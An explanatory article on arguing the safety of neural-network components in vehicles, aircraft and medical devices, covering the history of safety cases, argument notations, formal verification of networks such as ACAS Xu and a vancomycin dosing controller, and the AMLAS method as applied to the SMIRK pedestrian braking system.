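# Safety arguments for AI components that cannot be proved safe

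## What a safety argument is and whom it must convince

A safety case is the documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that a maker or operator uses to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear reactors, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft for decades. They now also write them for cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices that contain a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Mathematical proof settles only narrow questions about such a network, so its makers have to argue from other evidence: how they built and trained it, how often it failed in tests, what the rest of the machine does when the network fails, and how it has performed in service. The safety argument is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim of safety. The component is the part of the machine that contains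 the trained model, as distinct from the whole car, aircraft or device.

A widely quoted definition, from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, requires a structured argument that rests on evidence and makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular use and a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still starts from this definition when discussing the most capable AI systems. The environment matters because a pedestrian detector may be safe on a fenced campus at 20 km/h but lethal on a motorway at night. A safety claim therefore has no definite meaning without a stated operating domain: the places, weather, speeds or patients for which the maker claims safety.

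### Where the practice came from

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to require safety cases. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965. The legislation introduced licences for nuclear sites and a duty to produce a safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries. Wilkinson, who worked in the offshore safety section of Australia's industry department, follows the idea into chemicals and oil in *Safety Cases* (2002). An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people on the site in 1974, and a chemical disaster struck Seveso in Italy two years later. From 1984, British manufacturers that handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore industry still had no such requirement in 1988, when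 167 men died in the Piper Alpha platform disaster. Lord Cullen's public inquiry endorsed the safety case, and the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, then applied it offshore.

Railways followed in 1994, during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996. Civil aviation only partly adopted the practice. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, expects safety cases for the services and projects it deals with, but authorities certify aircraft without them, and that side of the industry has extremely low accident rates.

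Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals instead of prescribing solutions. Wilkinson illustrates the two styles with old British factory law. Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left employers to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case regime goes further than the fencing rule. The regulator sets the goals, and the operator must explain how its installation meets them and why anyone should believe that it does.

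This freedom suits technology that does not yet have good detailed rules. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs recommend the method for AI systems for this reason, in an article for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. But an approver can no longer rely on a checklist and has to judge each argument on its merits. It is unclear whether this approach makes industries safer. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them; industries adopted the practice because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit.

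### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases*, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, defines the standard terms. A claim is an assertion that someone can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for example that nuclear fuel stays intact as a barrier to fission products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

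The British firm Adelard developed the claims-arguments-evidence scheme, which arranges these three elements in a diagram. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, and the claims at the bottom are precise enough for evidence to support or refute them directly. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) uses the scheme to outline a case for an experimental self-driving vehicle, from claims about the vehicle and its social setting down to claims about the trained model inside it.

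In an invented example, a hospital runs a driverless shuttle, and a neural network in its camera unit detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. The safety case for the detector consists of six statements.

1. Top claim: on the hospital's loop road, in daylight and below 20 km/h, injuries that the detector causes stay within the limit that the hospital and the approver agreed.
2. Subclaim: the detector misses people in the shuttle's path so rarely that the resulting injuries use up at most half of the limit.
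3. Subclaim: the detector reports people who are not there so rarely that injuries from needless hard braking, which can throw standing passengers, use up at most the other half.
4. Side claim: the detector can cause injury in no other way.
5. Evidence about missed people: results of test drives on the loop road, with 3,000 pedestrian crossings.
6. Evidence about needless braking: brake logs from six months of driving without passengers.

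The argument is the reasoning that connects them. Injuries come only from missed people or phantom people, and each source accounts for at most half of the limit, so the total stays within it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, serves the same purpose with more kinds of symbol. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is called a "goal" and drawn as a rectangle, and a reference to evidence is called a "solution" and drawn as a circle. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the lower goals support the higher one; for the shuttle it would read "argument over every way in which the detector can cause injury". The shuttle's operating domain would go in a context symbol. Two kinds of oval hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads show support,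 and arrows with hollow heads attach context.

To redraw the shuttle example in GSN, the designer must either make the side claim a goal and put evidence beneath it, or make it an assumption, which in GSN is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. The standard's own introductory example uses an assumption, the easier option. Its strategy of eliminating all hazards rests on the assumption that the engineers have identified all credible hazards, which can leave much of the argument unsupported.

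Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that claims-arguments-evidence and GSN differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though the more substantial difference is in emphasis. Users of claims-arguments-evidence tend to write out at length why a step holds, while users of GSN rely more on the structure of the diagram. Both notations take some learning, and the *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for a British combat aircraft, devotes its first annex to explaining GSN. Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true, as the GSN standard warns.

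### Steps that guarantee and steps that support

A step in an argument is deductive when the subclaims guarantee the claim. It is inductive when the subclaims support the claim, perhaps strongly, but could all be true while the claim is false. The shuttle's top step is deductive because of the side claim. Without it, the two subclaims would only support the conclusion, because a third route to injury might exist. There is in fact a third route, since the detector may recognise a person correctly but half a second too late. A reviewer who points this out has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. The designer then has to add a subclaim about delay, find evidence for it, and divide the limit three ways.

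The steps from evidence to subclaims are inductive. Three thousand crossings without a miss make it more likely that misses are rare, but they don't guarantee that the next crossing will be free of one. Deductive steps higher up in the argument cannot remove this doubt, but they can confine it to known places. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every reasoning step to be deductive in the end, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide". Where that seems impossible, they want the argument's author to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is less strict and allows inductive steps if each crosses a threshold of probability or credibility fixed in advance.

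The stricter standard is hard to meet for neural networks. A designer might list the known weaknesses of trained models and show how the project dealt with each. That step is deductive only if the list is complete, and nobody can currently show that any such list is complete.

### What counts as acceptably safe

No useful machine is free of risk, so "acceptably" needs a test, and engineers and regulators use several. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The principle goes back to a court case of 1949 over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must take a safety measure unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a rough formula, the operator may leave a measure out only if

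*C* > *k* × *B*,

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *B* is the value of the harm it would prevent, and *k* is a factor above 1 that tilts the decision towards safety. With *k* at 3, a measure that costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of harm is still compulsory, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. There is no agreed value for *k*, and the Health and Safety Executive treats such sums as an aid to expert judgement and not a replacement for it.

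A fixed numerical limit leaves out cost. It may cap the failure probability per demand, the chance that the component fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is needed, or the deaths that a new system adds to those people already face. Another approach requires the system to be no worse than whatever it replaces, which for driverless cars usually means human drivers. This is easy to explain to the public, but it depends on a trustworthy safety figure for what is being replaced. Average safety can also improve while one group, such as cyclists, fares worse.

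The three criteria can give different results for the same component. Suppose, with figures chosen for illustration, that a camera unit misses one stop sign in 200, human drivers on the same roads miss one in 100, and no affordable measure would improve the camera. The unit is then as safe as is reasonably practicable, and it does better than the drivers it replaces. But a car that passes five stop signs a day would miss one about every 40 days, and if the limit were one miss in 100,000, the unit's miss rate would be 500 times too high. Now suppose a later version misses one sign in a million. It meets the limit and easily beats human drivers, but if a nearly free software change would halve the remaining misses, a maker that leaves the change out fails the test of reasonable practicability.

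British practice combines two of these ideas. An operator may not run a system whose risk is above a certain level, however expensive it would be to improve. Below that level, the operator must do what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk until it is negligible.

The duty has critics. Automatic Train Protection brakes a train when the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. British Rail decided against fitting it across its whole network after an analysis suggested that the costs far outweighed the benefits. Sujan and colleagues report that opponents of such decisions think an organisation that rejects an effective measure because of its price has in effect accepted a preventable accident. The objection is strongest where the victims had no part in the activity, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant or a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Taken literally, though, it sets no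 point at which an operator may stop, since the operator can nearly always buy another safety measure.

### Designers, approvers and users

A safety argument must first convince the designers, here including the companies that operate the finished system, because they decide what to build, what to change and when the evidence is good enough to put the system forward. ONR describes the organisation with the legal duty for safety as the owner and prime user of the safety case, and Lord Cullen's inquiry treated satisfying the regulator as a secondary purpose. Preparing a safety case can also reveal problems to the operator. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing one for an oil platform from the 1970s, realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million on modifications.

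Approvers are the regulators, certification bodies and independent assessors who decide whether the system may enter use, and on what conditions. According to Wilkinson, they challenge the operator's analysis but do not repeat it, because only the operator knows the installation well enough. Once the regulator has accepted an offshore safety case, it is an offence to run the facility in a way that departs from it. An approver therefore makes a binding decision with less knowledge than the designer has, based on a document whose author wants approval.

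Users, such as drivers, pilots and doctors, decide whether to rely on the system on a particular occasion. Most of them will never read the safety case, but they receive operating rules, instructions and training based on it, all of which ONR counts among its outputs. The attendant on the hospital shuttle, for example, needs to know that the argument covers only daylight. Otherwise, the attendant may let the shuttle run after sunset, when the argument doesn't apply, even if it is sound.

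All three groups have a harder job with a trained network than with hand-written software. Programmers write code to meet a specification, and an assessor can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. Training instead adjusts many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues add that for perception tasks such as recognising pedestrians, it is notoriously difficult even to specify what the software should do, and without a specification there is nothing exact to verify.

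## What formal verification of a neural network proves and leaves open

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a precisely stated property for every input in a given set. Unlike the 3,000 test crossings for the shuttle's pedestrian detector, a proof would cover inputs in that set that nobody has tried, so it could replace an inductive step in the safety argument with a deductive one. Engineers can already produce such proofs for small control networks that take a few numbers as input. For networks that interpret camera images, the properties they can prove are still far from the ones that matter for safety.

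### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of this research concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose the hospital shuttle also has a tiny network that helps to keep it in its lane. The input *x* is the shuttle's position, from 0 at the left edge of the lane to 1 at the right edge. The output *y* is the strength of the steering correction. The network has two ReLUs:

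*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The correction is 0 in the middle of the lane and 1 at either edge. If a correction above 1.5 could throw standing passengers off their feet, the property to prove is that *y* ≤ 1.5 for every *x* from 0 to 1.

A solver can prove the property by searching for a counterexample, a position in the lane where *y* exceeds 1.5, and finding none. Each ReLU is either active or at zero, and once the solver fixes the state of each one, the network reduces to a linear formula. With only the first ReLU active, *y* = 2*x* − 1, which exceeds 1.5 only if *x* is above 1.25. With only the second active, *y* = 1 − 2*x*, which exceeds 1.5 only if *x* is below −0.25. Both ranges are outside the lane. The other two combinations can occur only at *x* = 0.5, where *y* is 0. No counterexample exists, so the property holds at all of the infinitely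 many positions in the lane.

The other way, abstract interpretation, replaces exact values with ranges that are certain to contain them. For *x* from 0 to 1, each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it doesn't account for the fact that the two ReLUs are never both large. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses a tighter bound. If the sum *c* inside a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the output is at most *u*(*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, which gives *h*₁ ≤ *x* and *h*₂ ≤ 1 − *x*. Therefore *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property without case analysis.

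Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one. The best current tools therefore compute bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### Ten properties of a collision avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is too big for current aircraft computers, which have hundreds of megabytes of memory according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.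 Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks with an algorithm that delays splitting each ReLU into its two cases. The algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split.

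| Property | Requirement | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4 | In certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Held on all | 11 hours |
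| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a particular region, for example "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | Held | 89 hours |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not given |
| 8 | With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

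Reluplex proved six of the ten properties on every network tested, which took about ten days of computing in total, excluding runs that timed out. The failure of property 8 exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The failures of property 2 were harmless because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable.

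The ten properties have since become a standard benchmark at an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which the benchmark had 186 problems, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, showing that the property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for networks of this size.

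### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The mistake in property 2 was easy to recognise because the property is stated in terms engineers understand, such as distance and speed. ACAS Xu also has a complete specification in the form of the original table, and Christensen and colleagues use it to correct the networks wherever they depart from it. A camera network has no comparable specification. One for the pedestrian detector would have to state, for every possible grid of pixel values, whether it shows a person, including a child half hidden by a van and someone in a wheelchair under an umbrella. Ehlers makes the same point about handwriting, since nobody can formally define the difference between a 2 and a 7. Engineers who had such a definition could program the detector directly, and Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) add in *Certified Control* that engineers use machine learning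 for perception because they lack one.

The missing definition might be learned from examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried this on an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never outputs a point far to the left when the road bends right. To define "the road bends right", they trained a small classifier on labelled images and attached it to a late layer of the network. A solver then searched for values at that layer for which the classifier detects a right bend while the network outputs a point far to the left. The proof covers only the layers after that one, which also makes the problem much smaller. The search covers only the range of values that the training images produced, so the car needs a separate runtime monitor to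 check the network during use and raise a warning when a new image produces values outside that range.

With these restrictions, they proved the property, but they could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did barely better than chance, probably because the late layers no longer contained the information. Even a good classifier may miss a right bend in, say, one image in 100. The proof does not cover those images, and only tests can show how often such misses occur.

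A more recent approach places an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's benchmarks, an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two values that vary the surroundings. The generator turns these into an image, and the controller turns the image into a steering command. Most of the tools solved all 60 problems. Engineers can write sensible requirements about position and heading, so this approach solves much of the problem for steering. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to check whether these include, for example, a wet taxiway at dusk. Pedestrians are harder because a handful of numbers can't describe all the ways people can look.

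### Cost grows with the size of the network

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems take time that grows exponentially with problem size in the worst case. Typical cases are much easier. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The field is also widening. The main track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

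These results somewhat overstate what the tools can do, because many of the networks are simplified so that the tools have a chance of verifying them. The benchmark closest to the shuttle's detector uses a version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaces YOLO's main part with a much smaller network. The benchmark for vision transformers, a common design for image networks, uses models with two or three layers that classify about 60% of images correctly.

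Designers can also make networks easier to verify. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, recommend small networks, many narrow layers instead of a few wide ones, and families of small networks like the 45 in ACAS Xu. A newer method, certified training, trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. For images, this has a high price. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

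| Largest change to each pixel value | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Provably correct under every such change | Timed out after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 of its range | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 of its range | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 of its range | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 of its range | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

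These classifiers are state of the art among networks with provable robustness, but those trained to withstand the larger changes misclassify more than four in ten unchanged photographs. A pedestrian detector with that error rate would be useless, no matter what anyone could prove about it. Designing networks for verification works well for controllers with few inputs, but it has so far worked poorly for networks that process camera images.

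### Proofs around samples leave gaps between them

Without a definition of "pedestrian", researchers usually prove something more modest about image networks, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input *x*′ that satisfies

‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ ≤ δ,

which means that no single number in the input changes by more than δ. The definition can also be applied to ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one of its networks. At one of them, they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so.

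Such a proof shows that the label stays the same near the sample, but not that the label is right. If the detector mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin, it may make the same mistake on every nearby input. The proof also covers only inputs within the distance δ, which is often tiny. One benchmark in the competition tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera shifts by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 0.01 mm in about two millionths of a second. Covering one metre of travel this way would take about 50,000 proofs for one object under one lighting condition.

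If a network has few inputs, verification can cover the whole region of interest instead of only the areas around samples. The ACAS Xu properties take this approach, and another benchmark in the competition covers the entire bounded state space of control systems with two to six variables. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems. Katz and colleagues also defined a global form of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on every pair of nearby inputs, but they proved it only for small networks.

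In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that existing methods can provide provable safety guarantees for images, and propose aiming for statistical guarantees instead. Local robustness results would then be one piece of evidence for estimating how often the network fails. That seems the most sensible use for them, but it gives up the main attraction of proof, which is that it covers inputs nobody sampled.

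### The proof is about a model

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of them and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every instruction exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, and worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to find which earlier positions could lead to it. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded them to a grid. When the method failed to prove safety, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding,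 also let the aircraft collide. An approver who had seen only the six proven properties might well have thought the system safer than it was.

A proof may also fail to match the running network because proofs usually treat the network's calculations as exact, while processors round their results. Reluplex's own calculations are rounded too, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does not guarantee correct answers. Verification tools also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

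The natural response is to bring more of the world into the proof. A drug-dosing study from 2026 shows how much this can achieve.

### Vancomycert, where proof does much of the work

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may cause the treatment to fail. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 192 ReLUs in two hidden layers to choose a dose every 12 hours, based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit *L*, however long the treatment lasts. A solver for neural networks can't prove this alone, since it handles only one decision at a time and only linear conditions, so they divided the work.

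1. They modelled the body as a single container that absorbs and eliminates the drug at rates that depend on the patient. In this model, a dose *D* raises the concentration by at most *K* × *D*, where *K* is a constant for each patient.
2. They stated a property of a single decision. If *f*(*c*) is the dose that the network chooses at concentration *c*, then for every *c* from 0 to *L*,

   *c* + *K* × *f*(*c*) ≤ *L*.

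For example, with a limit of 20 units, a current concentration of 14 and a *K* of 0.5, the network may give at most 12 units. This condition is linear, so a solver can check it for every permitted combination of temperature, blood count, age and weight.
3. They used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to extend the result to any number of doses. By the time the next dose is due, the effect of all earlier doses has peaked and can only decline. If the concentration is within the limit at that moment, the property in step 2 keeps it there until the following dose, and the same reasoning applies to each later dose.

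This improves on a property like those of ACAS Xu because the conclusion is about the patient's blood over unlimited time, not just one output of the network. The specification is also easy to state, since the harm to avoid is a number above a limit.

The questions that the proof leaves open are mostly medical. The model assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for such infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The value of *K* must be right for the patient, and it changes if the kidneys begin to fail. The training data came from a simulation. The researchers did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy the safety property without controlling the infection.

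The formal part also has gaps. Rocq accepts the solver's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof. The final theorem also adds up only the doses that the network gave, not any drug already in the blood at the start. This is probably easy to fix, since the property in step 2 does count that drug. But a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a person has to notice what the statement omits.

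### Would cheaper proofs help?

AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs in mathematics, and the same ability should reduce the human effort that verification takes. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. The Rocq part of Vancomycert takes the same kind of work, and Sirman and colleagues expect the time involved to limit its appeal to industry. If AI does most of that work, proofs about the vehicle's motion, the patient's response, or the conventional software around a network could become practical for designers.

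AI can also build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding assistant Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. It was one of the three tools that solved all the ACAS Xu problems, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. But even with better tools, some true properties of networks have no short proof, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

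Machine checking would help most with errors in the verifiers. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds. A small, trusted program could then confirm the result, and it would no longer matter whether a person or an AI system had written the verifier. Vancomycert could replace its axiom with such a proof.

None of this supplies a missing specification. A mathematician can usually state a theorem before asking an AI system to prove it, but nobody can yet express the requirement "the detector reports every pedestrian" in terms of pixels. An AI system could propose a definition, perhaps as another large network, but engineers would have to check it against images that people had labelled, which is how they already test the detector.

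## Arguing from how the component was specified, trained and tested

Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian in pixels can still set targets for a detector, train it on suitable images and test it on new ones. A safety argument built on this work has five premises:

1. The safety requirements on the component are right, so a component that meets them adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk.
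2. The data for training and testing match those requirements.
3. The engineers trained the model soundly and had good reasons for choosing it over other candidates.
4. Independent tests show that the model meets the requirements.
5. The result still holds once the engineers have installed the component in the machine.

The conclusion is that the component is acceptably safe in its operating domain. Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, so an approver also needs reasons to expect similar behaviour on the rest. The premises about data and training provide those reasons.

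### Six stages and their evidence

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case on these premises. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage has an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which developers complete with their own evidence.

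| Stage | What the developers have to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the machine's safety requirements fall on the component | Descriptions of the machine, its operating domain and the component's role |
| 2. Requirements | The targets for the model capture those safety requirements | The targets, and results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data suit the targets | Data requirements with a justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team produced them, and checks on the result |
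| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the final choice were appropriate | A development log and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets every target on data that the developers have not seen | Test results or proofs, and a record of how the testers stayed independent |
| 6. Deployment | The installed component still meets its safety requirements | Tests of the whole machine in realistic scenarios, and a log of expected errors |

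The first template contains an explicit assumption that the analysis of the whole machine found the right safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for this to the machine's own safety case. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that an AMLAS case can be faultless and still support an unsafe component if those requirements are wrong.

The targets in the second stage must cover performance, such as the share of pedestrians detected, and robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In the third stage, the data must have four properties:

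- Relevant data resemble what the component will process in use. For a network that reads X-rays in British hospitals, the images should come from the types of machine that those hospitals have.
- Complete data cover the ways in which the operating domain varies. For a network that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to cover. Full coverage is usually impossible, so the developers have to record the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.
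- Accurate data have correct labels. One model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.
- Balanced data contain enough examples of each group. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure did not meet this condition, since 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

The developers use one data set to build the model and another for their own tests. They do not see the verification set, because if they knew which images the model failed on, they could train it to pass on those images without removing the underlying weakness. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the verification set to look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

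### A braking system with a public safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They believe this was the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. They published the code, the images and the whole safety case.

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads through open fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h. The domain includes no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK is not designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road.

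A simulated radar detects objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLO detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution filter checks whether the object resembles the training data. The filter is a second network, which compresses the part of the image around the object and then reconstructs it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake for it, even if later images look normal. If the object passes the filter and a few simple rules, for example that a pedestrian must be on the ground, SMIRK brakes at full power.

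The team identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake unnecessarily, which can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The requirements are therefore much stricter about false detections than about misses.

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric solids. The team ran 616 scenarios with each figure and 20 with each solid, and placed each figure and solid in only one data set:

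| Data set | Human figures | Solids |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The verification set has 208,884 images. SMIRK's main results on it were as follows:

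| Measure | Stated limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, as a share of all images | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

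SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process at least ten images per second, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

Neither version of SMIRK's detector, with or without the filter, meets every requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets them all. With the filter, the detector fails the requirement on runs of five images under the specified limit of 1%. Borg and colleagues applied a limit of 3% when they evaluated this requirement. Without the filter, the detector fails the requirement on false detections.

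### Where the limits came from

The 93% figure comes from an example performance requirement in the AMLAS guidance, which does not derive it from any level of risk. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. This shows that SMIRK can reach 93%, but whether that is safe enough depends on how many people a system that only just reached it would hit.

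A percentage of images is not enough to answer that question. SMIRK's camera takes ten images per second. If the detector missed 7% of images at random, it would miss a person in all five images of a run less than twice in a million runs. But if it always missed the same people, perhaps because of their clothes, it would never detect one pedestrian in 14. The requirement on runs of five images guards against this, so relaxing it from 1% to 3% matters.

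The calculation behind the 93% requirement is also odd. Borg and colleagues divide the number of detected pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. In images that show a pedestrian within 80 m, the detector found the pedestrian 99.9% of the time on its own and 98.0% of the time with the filter.

The strict limit on false detections is also hard to justify. Needless braking is dangerous mainly because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and SMIRK's operating domain contains no other vehicles.

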